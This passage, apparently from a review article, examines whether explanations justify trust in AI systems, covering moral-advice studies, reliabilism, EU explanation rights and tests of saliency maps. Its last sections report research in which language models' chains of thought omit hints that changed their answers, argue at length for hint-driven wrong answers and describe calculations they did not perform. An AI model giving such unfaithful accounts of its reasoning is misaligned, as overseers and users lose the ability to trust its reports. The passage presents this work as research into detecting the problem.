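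If such a governor blocked every decision it found no justification for, the bank's customers would have grounds to trust that each decision was within the rules, provided that the rules were sound and the governor applied them correctly. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, this is a contract that the whole system can maintain even if the model inside it is unreliable.

The governor's reasons would not give applicants grounds to trust that the bank treats similar people alike. Suppose 100 applicants exceed the debt limit, and the model refuses the 40 who live in one district and accepts the other 60. The governor can give each of the 40 the same true and lawful reason. None of them will learn that the bank lent to people elsewhere with the same debts. Someone would have to study the model or compare its decisions across districts to discover this.

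Baum and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because the reasons it gives are the ones it used. Its account explains the decision, and also justifies it if the principles and weights are right. Baum and colleagues note that somebody could construct similar arguments for an opaque system after it has made a decision, but these might not reflect the system's true reasons.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) give people the task of justifying decisions. They argue that moral duties hold between beings who could trade places. A bank employee could one day need a loan, and the applicant could work for the bank, so each can recognise the other's claim to fair treatment. An AI system can never be in the applicant's position, so it can't share such duties. An employee who approves its recommendation just because "the AI said so" becomes its instrument. If she knows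 what the recommendation depended on, she can decide whether those are good reasons and either adopt them as her own or reject them.

On this view, the system has to describe accurately what influenced its output, but it doesn't have to give moral reasons, because the employee supplies the moral judgment. This role is demanding, since she needs the time and knowledge to assess the reasons and the authority to overrule the system. The view fails if the explanation is false, because she would then be endorsing reasons that played no part in the decision.

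### How people respond to moral advice from AI

People say they are wary of moral advice from machines. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. The gap was wider when the advice was utilitarian, aiming for the best overall outcome, than when it appealed to duties. Research by Myers and Everett, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, suggests one cause: people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans and trust it less for being so.

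Some people distrust a machine even when it agrees with them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Several who were advised by the robot accepted its conclusion for their own reasons, for example because fewer people would die, but refused to give it credit. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

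Despite this wariness, people can find the advice useful and be influenced by it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, and showed 187 people the columnist's advice and advice from the older language model GPT-4. The participants, who included laypeople, business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. In the 12-country study, participants moved their moral judgments towards the AI's advice although they trusted it less than a human's.

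If reasons gave people better grounds for trust, advice with a good argument should influence them more than advice without one. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Their 1,269 participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser.

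| Source of the advice | Said pushing is right, when advised to push | Said pushing is right, when advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the argument made no significant difference, whichever source people thought it came from. Yet among those who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without. The argument seems to have made the advice more convincing without making people any more selective about following it.

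Krügel and colleagues suspect that people accept advice on such dilemmas because it relieves them of a painful choice, and that they find reasons for their answer afterwards. One participant in the kidney interviews described this relief, saying that if a computer weighed the criteria fairly, it would be possible to trust its answer "and not feel guilty". The experiment used only one imaginary dilemma, and its participants had nothing to lose by answering badly. It also compared ChatGPT's arguments only with no argument, so it doesn't show whether people would reject advice that came with a terrible argument.

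People's readiness to follow advice is a problem if the advice has systematic faults. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that language models consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A model with this tendency might advise someone against leaving a job if she asked whether to leave, and against staying if she asked whether to stay. It could give a sensible argument each time, and she would have no reason to suspect that her wording had determined the answer. Tone can also mislead. In *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which trust depended on how well an AI's communication style suited the seriousness of the situation. A developer can adjust that style without improving the reasoning.

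Reasons do seem to matter when people choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who put family first, the replies were:

- **Same decision, other reasons:** turn the promotion down, because this keeps you free for a bigger offer later.
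- **Same reasons, other decision:** take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.
- **Both the same:** turn the promotion down, because being there is how you care for your children.

In 40% of cases, participants chose the adviser that gave reasons matching their own but recommended the opposite decision, significantly more often than they chose either of the others. This could be sensible, since an adviser that starts from the same values and reaches another conclusion may have noticed something new. But the choice may not reflect justified trust. A language model wrote the replies to fit each combination of decision and values, so the stated reasons had not led to the recommendation. Participants would have found an adviser that merely imitated their values just as attractive.

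The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and shifted towards the adviser that shared both the participants' reasons and their decisions. Participants also became more cautious as the tasks gave AI more control. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the figures reflect what people say they would delegate, not what they actually delegate.

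People may accept AI more readily if it checks moral decisions instead of making them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared making sure that others follow moral rules with making moral decisions, in an experiment with 302 people. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. People asked about checking were also more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35%, against 18%). Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor would do the checking, while the hospital robot has to decide for itself whether to leave a patient who may be dying.

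## The case for trusting tested reliability instead of explanations

Patients can reasonably trust a medicine because of evidence that it helps, even if nobody knows how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and scientists are still unsure why it works. These examples count against Baum and colleagues' view that people cannot reasonably trust a machine just because it behaves well.

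The philosopher Alex John London thinks doctors should judge AI systems in the same way. As Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London points out that medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work. He sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain would miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests.

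Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and the way staff keep records. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, but developers often test a model only against old records. London therefore wants hospitals to use a system only for the task researchers tested it on, to run trials comparing it with ordinary care, and to keep checking it afterwards.

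A model's record is a reason to trust it only for the task on which it was tested. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in its data because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. The network's record was a reason to trust it to predict who would die under existing treatment, but not to decide who could safely go home. Researchers noticed the problem by reading a simpler model trained on the same data, so this case also supports readable models.

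### The "false hope" of explaining one patient's result

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, and her co-authors call explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heat map of a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung, but doctors still don't know what the model responded to there. It could have been a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. If doctors assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for, they become more confident without good reason. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend testing models thoroughly instead, including on data from other hospitals.

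People who favor tested reliability over explanations still see some uses for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases. Unlike a doctor deciding about one patient, an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of cases.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions to others. Part of this argument is about what happens when doctors use explanations, and only experiments can settle that part.

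### Computational reliabilism

Even if explanations fall short, supporters of testing still have to show that a good record is enough. To do this, they turn to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a tree ahead without knowing how eyes work.

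Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this theory to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is right because a reliable system calculated it, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

People who favor tested reliability also argue that explanation methods only shift the problem of trust from the model to the explanation. A doctor needs a reason to believe that a heat map reflects what the model did, but the program that drew it is another algorithm she cannot inspect. This is a good objection to accepting heat maps without checking them, but it doesn't apply to rule lists or counterfactuals, which a bank can check against the model itself.

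Their formal claim comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

*P*(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > *P*(next results are trustworthy | the earlier results were right by luck)

Success gives grounds for trust only if it comes from something about the system that will continue. A run of correct answers is limited evidence of this. If dose-AI made a mistake in 1% of cases, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Three hundred successes may not be enough evidence to trust it with a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

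Durán and Jongsma therefore look for several kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators.

| Indicator | What it could involve for dose-AI |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing its calculations with known solutions, and its doses with data from real patients |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether its doses depend on a doubtful assumption in the model |
| History of implementations | Learning from the successes and failures of similar software |
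| Expert knowledge | Having cancer specialists assess the system and its doses |

Some past implementations have been disastrous. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were hard to understand, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism.

Durán also explains why high accuracy isn't enough to make a system reliable. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because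 who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects criminality to the shape of a face.

This verdict is sensible, but it makes reliabilism more dependent on explanation than it first appears. Experts could dismiss Wu and Zhang's network because they knew it used only faces. If a model uses hundreds of items from a medical record, experts may need an explanation to learn whether it relies on anything equally doubtful. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators. Durán also leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, so a hospital whose specialists distrust an accurate system would get little guidance.

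### How a good record stops applying

Durán warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although reporters later found many claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgment.

A model's accuracy record can become misleading even if the model keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a system for reading X-rays is right for 97% of patients without a metal implant and 70% of patients with one.

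| | Patients without an implant | Patients with an implant | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that tested the system | 900 | 100 | 94.3% |
| Orthopaedic clinic that buys it | 500 | 500 | 83.5% |

The clinic would be wrong to expect 94.3%. The average also misleads a doctor at the first hospital if her patient has an implant, because 70% is the more relevant figure.

A defender of testing can reply that the hospital should publish accuracy for each group. This helps, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. If measured accuracy is 70% in a group of 100 patients, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. If only ten of them also have a rare lung disease, the margin for those ten is about 28 points. Every patient belongs to some combination of groups that is too small to test, and an explanation of the individual decision could add useful information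 there if it is faithful.

### Ferrario and Loi on trust and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi accept that tests can justify trust in AI, and ask whether explanations can add to it. Their answer depends on a view of trust as relying on something without monitoring it. Monitoring is any attempt to find out whether the system has done its job properly, such as asking a colleague for a second opinion. Their argument runs as follows:

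1. The more a doctor trusts a system, the less she monitors it while relying on it.
2. Her trust is justified and warranted only if she monitors less because she has good reason to believe that the system is reliable, and its reliability is the cause of that belief.
3. Explanations would therefore have to give her evidence of reliability that entitles her to monitor less.
4. Explaining an output doesn't measure how often the system is right. Tests do that.
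5. An explanation helps her examine a suspicious output, but examining outputs is monitoring.
6. Explanations therefore don't add to her justified trust in the system.

Explanations may still lead some doctors to trust a system more, but on this argument they would have no good reason to. Ferrario and Loi contrast two doctors who both check a system very little. One is justified in doing so because she has used the system many times, learned its pattern of errors and discussed its workings with the engineers. The other likes the interface and has heard colleagues praise it, which doesn't justify checking so little.

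Much of the argument depends on its first step. Miller defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is compatible with checking. A doctor might read an explanation, find that it makes medical sense, and become more willing to act on that result even though a mistake would be serious. She would then have better grounds for trusting that one decision, but not for letting the system work unsupervised. Ferrario and Loi's conclusion is sound for trust in the system as a whole but less convincing for trust in a single output.

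Checking explanations might also reduce the need to check them later. A doctor who has found no fault in months of explanations may feel entitled to read fewer of them. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can justify more trust later only if they have helped developers improve the system, and that separate tests must confirm the improvement. They call this contribution "indirect and inessential".

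The case for trusting tested reliability is strongest when future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a dermatologist knows that a system was right about 300 moles. For similar patients, she learns more from that record than she would from 300 explanations. But if she moves to a clinic that photographs moles next to a ruler, the old record may no longer apply. Faithful explanations showing that the system relied on the mole and not on the background would give her some reason to expect it to stay accurate there.

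The explanations for Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier indicated that it would fail on web pages. Ferrario and Loi could answer, correctly, that a test on web pages would also have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of running that test.

Explanations can justify checking an AI system's decisions less often later, but they are much more likely to give good grounds for checking more. A single explanation that points to the background of a photograph is enough to make a doctor suspicious, while 300 good explanations cannot rule out a fault that appears only in unusual photographs.

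### Trusting the doctor and the system together

A patient usually deals with a doctor who uses AI, not with the AI alone. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations may add to the patient's justified trust in the doctor and the AI together, for the same reason that they don't add to the doctor's trust in the AI.

In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then sees that the pixels that mattered most to its output are far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment. His monitoring makes the pair more reliable than the system alone. Public trust in medical AI therefore requires trust that doctors will not rely on it completely.

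Whether the doctor and the system are more reliable together depends on how well the doctor spots the system's errors. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 of 100 patients, and the doctor can accept or reverse each answer.

| Doctor | Errors corrected | Right answers reversed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks and judges well | 4 | 1 | 93 |
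| Checks and is too suspicious | 4 | 6 | 88 |

If the system's accuracy is *a*, the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and she reverses a share *w* of its right answers, then

accuracy of the pair = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

For a system that is 90% accurate, checking helps only if *c* is more than nine times *w*. At 99% accuracy, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*. As systems improve, explanations have to help the doctor tell wrong answers from right ones more precisely, so the case for explanations is strongest when systems are useful but still make many mistakes.

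In 2022, Ferrario and Loi thought that explanations could stand in for evidence about the pair, because hospitals had little data on how well individual doctors worked with AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend computational reliabilism to such pairs. A pair achieves complementarity if its error is lower than both the human's alone and the system's alone:

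*L*(pair) < min{*L*(human), *L*(system)}

A history of achieving this is one sign that people can rely on the pair, but it is not enough by itself. A poor doctor and a poor system can meet the condition and still do badly. An average gain can also hide harm to one group of patients, or take more of the doctor's time than it is worth. And since nobody can calculate the gain until the right answers are known, a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept today's result.

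### What a record of the system alone leaves out

Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes should not judge a system by its accuracy alone, because users may use an accurate system badly. In one study he discusses, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The group with the more accurate system also spent less time on the task, apparently because the system's quality made them less careful.

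People can also ignore good advice. In another study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

These results are a strong objection to buying a system based on its test score. They are a weaker objection to reliabilism, because a hospital or employer could test people and systems together, as Ferrario and colleagues propose. They also don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that in most studies, showing people influential inputs or counterfactuals has produced little or no improvement. He is more hopeful about explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check.

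His practical proposal is to give opaque systems jobs in which nobody has to approve or reject their final answer:

- **Sepsis:** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- **Breast screening:** A radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, and the hospital calls the patient back if either finds something suspicious.
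- **Insurance:** A system approves straightforward claims. An employee assesses all the others without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every refusal.

In these cases, tested reliability justifies using the system, while people can still explain the decisions that others are likely to dispute. This arrangement won't suit every task. A bank that adopted the insurer's method, for example, would need enough staff to assess every application its model did not approve.

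### Reasons that people can contest

Durán and Jongsma distinguish being justified in believing a reliable result from being justified in acting on it. If a trustworthy system predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately because the infection could be fatal, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also stress this distinction but still see reasons to fear opaque systems.

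A person affected by a decision may want to challenge it. If a bank refuses a loan, telling the applicant that its model is right 95% of the time gives him nothing to dispute. He can't discover that the bank used an old salary figure, or argue that it drew the wrong conclusion from a gap in his employment. Buijsman describes several philosophers who think people are owed reasons even if giving them wouldn't improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh, for example, bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around the rules and hold others to account for mistakes.

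These arguments don't always require an explanation of the model's calculation. Information about a system's purpose, data and error rates would let people object to the use of the system as a whole. But an applicant who accepts the system and thinks it misjudged him needs to know why he was refused.

European law now recognises this interest. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to the customer's data.

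According to the Court, the explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to Wachter and colleagues' proposal. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

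This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the duty by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies to most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording fits Buijsman's view that the decision needs explaining, not every step of the model. Article 86 applies only where other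 EU law does not already provide this right.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date is now uncertain. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act, which *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises as merely buying time. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting regulation moved the deadline for most of the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems. Someone refused credit in late 2026 therefore has a stronger basis for requesting an explanation under the GDPR.

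## Do explanations describe what the system actually did?

The Court of Justice's ruling entitles a refused customer to learn which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company can comply only if its explanation is faithful, which is hard to check for most post-hoc methods. Researchers use indirect tests because they can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons. If they knew those reasons, they wouldn't need the explanation.

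Much of the disagreement between the five views depends on the results of these tests. An unfaithful explanation can raise trust but can't justify it, because the reasons it gives played no part in the decision. Supporters of post-hoc explanation therefore need their methods to be at least roughly faithful. Rudin's readable models and Baum and colleagues' hospital robot avoid this problem because their explanations are the calculations that produced the decisions. Paths that a program finds in a knowledge graph after the decision can still be unfaithful. Supporters of tested reliability prefer not to depend on faithfulness at all.

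### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation attributes a decision to certain inputs, removing them should change the output more than removing others. Kauffmann and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their work on manufacturing defects. When they smoothed away the fine detail that explanations had pointed to, the program missed more than six times as many defects. This is good evidence that fine detail mattered, but they smoothed the whole photograph, so we can't tell from this test how much of the effect came from the background.

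Removing an input also gives the model something unlike its training data. A photograph with a grey square over one corner may get a different label because the square is unfamiliar, not because the corner mattered. The test can also miss important inputs when they contain much of the same information. If a loan form records both annual salary and monthly pay, deleting only one may leave the score unchanged, so both will look irrelevant even though the model depends heavily on income.

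### Comparing methods on the same decision

Another check is to explain the same decision in several ways and compare the results. The hypothetical applicant from earlier, whose income and debt gave him a score of 0.55, shows how much they can differ.

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one input and see how the score changes | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| LIME | +0.165 | −0.135 |
| Shapley values, first rule for missing inputs | +0.175 | −0.125 |
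| Shapley values, second rule for missing inputs | +0.125 | −0.075 |

In all four explanations, income helped him and debt hurt him. The first gives the two equal weight, while the others give income more. None of them is mistaken, because each measures something slightly different about the model. With dozens of inputs, such differences can change which factor ranks first, and a bank could choose whichever method made its refusals look most reasonable.

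If the lists disagree, the loan officer can't treat any one of them as the model's reasons, and she still doesn't know which suits her purpose. Agreement is also only weak evidence that the lists are right, because LIME and SHAP both work by hiding inputs. If the model behaves oddly on incomplete applications, the two methods may agree and both mislead her.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a neural network has learned. A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers it adjusts during training. The researchers replaced these with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and drew new heat maps as they went. If a heat map describes what the network learned, it should change substantially as the weights are replaced.

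Grad-CAM passed the test, and so did the simplest method, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using any model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people had not noticed the problem by looking at the pictures.

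In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned what a zero looks like. Similarly, if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

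For some methods, the maps looked similar before and after the network was randomized but had almost no correlation. Integrated Gradients multiplies its measure of each pixel's influence by the pixel's brightness, so the bird remained visible after much of the network was random. But the correlation between the old and new maps, counting whether each pixel had helped or hurt, fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a correlation near zero once the last layer was random. A doctor comparing the two maps by eye might miss the difference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the original methods as fully passing.

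Passing is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A program that used the weights to colour pixels in a meaningless pattern would pass, because changing the weights would change the pattern. Failing may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. On tasks designed to remove this problem, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as the simplest method did.

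### Planting a known cause

Those redesigned tasks used images containing both a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the researchers knew which object determined the answer. The heat maps highlighted the correct object, and they looked different from the maps for a random network.

Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier worked on the same principle, and nearly all the students who saw LIME's explanations noticed the planted snow. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals were worse at revealing a known cause, because they showed the influence of race for Black students but not for white ones.

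When researchers plant the cause of a system's decision, they know the right answer and can check the explanation against it, which they can't do in the other tests. But planted causes are usually simple and easy to see. A method that detects a system's reliance on snow may miss its reliance on a faint scanner texture, and in a hospital nobody knows beforehand what to look for.

### Explanations that mislead

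These tests look for accidental failures, but a company may also want its explanations to mislead. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that misleading explanations could persuade users to trust a biased model. The explanations closely matched the model's decisions but replaced the characteristics that made it biased with acceptable factors correlated with them.

This is the reverse of the COMPAS dispute, in which Rudin objected that ProPublica's approximation used race when the original formula might not. In both cases, close agreement with a model's outputs reveals little about how the model produced them. An auditor who can run the model can learn more by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in race, but a refused applicant can't do this. Adebayo and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that people can manipulate heat maps, so a method that passes laboratory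 tests may still mislead when somebody has a reason to tamper with it.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can explain themselves in words, and many now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one. Models learn to write from human text, so they can produce a convincing argument whether or not it influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg had the same worry about systems that imitate human explanations.

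The usual check plants a cause and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether language models' written explanations include what influenced their answers. They found that suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options changed what models answered, but the explanations left these influences out.

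In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems initially increased faithfulness, which then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

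Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios their explanations mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In one question about what increases cancer risk, the options include obesity and fish, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish is correct. A reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to suspect that the argument had nothing to do with the choice.

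### Newer models and stricter judges

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, R1 may have changed, and the two studies judged the reasoning differently.

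The method of judging alone can make a large difference to measured faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several procedures to the same 10,276 cases. In a stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A more lenient one accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

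| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, lenient procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All hints** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

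The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned it, but often in passing, before arguing for the answer on other grounds. A reader of such reasoning would know that the model had seen the opinion but not that it had changed the answer. The choice of procedure also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the lenient procedure and seventh under the strict one, so a hospital that picked a model by its published faithfulness rate might have picked a different one if the rate had been measured with the other procedure.

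People who see only the final answer learn much less. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. This matters because many developers now show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

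These rates come from questions with planted hints, so they may not reflect ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. It asked models opposite questions separately, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

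The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left out three-quarters of Anthropic's hints. Both results can be right, because the second test finds only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction. If a professor's opinion pushed a model towards one consistent answer, the test would not detect it. Developers have released newer models since these studies, so none of the figures is a reliable estimate for the systems people use in late 2026.

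### Comparing the stated method with the one inside

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model and check whether its explanation matches its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own method for doing it.

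This mismatch did no harm because the answer was correct, but others are more worrying. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of one. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, they found signs inside the model of the intermediate step Claude had written down. When they suggested an answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

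In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's answer is settled. They stopped R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict it from the model's internal numbers. They also made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether that reasoning had reached an answer.

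On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods often predicted the final answer from the start, well before a reader could have found it in the text. The model kept writing as if it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the text went on. A difference of zero means that both improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions but only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on general-knowledge questions and 0.227 on science questions.

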